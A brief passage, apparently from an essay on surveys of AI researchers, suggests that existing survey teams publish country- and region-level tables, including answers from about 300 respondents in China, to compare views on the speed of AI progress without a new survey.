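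Some progress is possible without a new survey. Zhang and colleagues kept individual answers private, because readers might recognise people in such a small field, but published detailed tables by country and region. O'Donovan and colleagues could publish similar tables for their roughly 300 respondents in China. The margin of error on the question about speed would be about five points, small enough to detect any large difference from researchers elsewhere. Zeng and Sun could also publish the answers of the 298 people in their survey who worked in AI.
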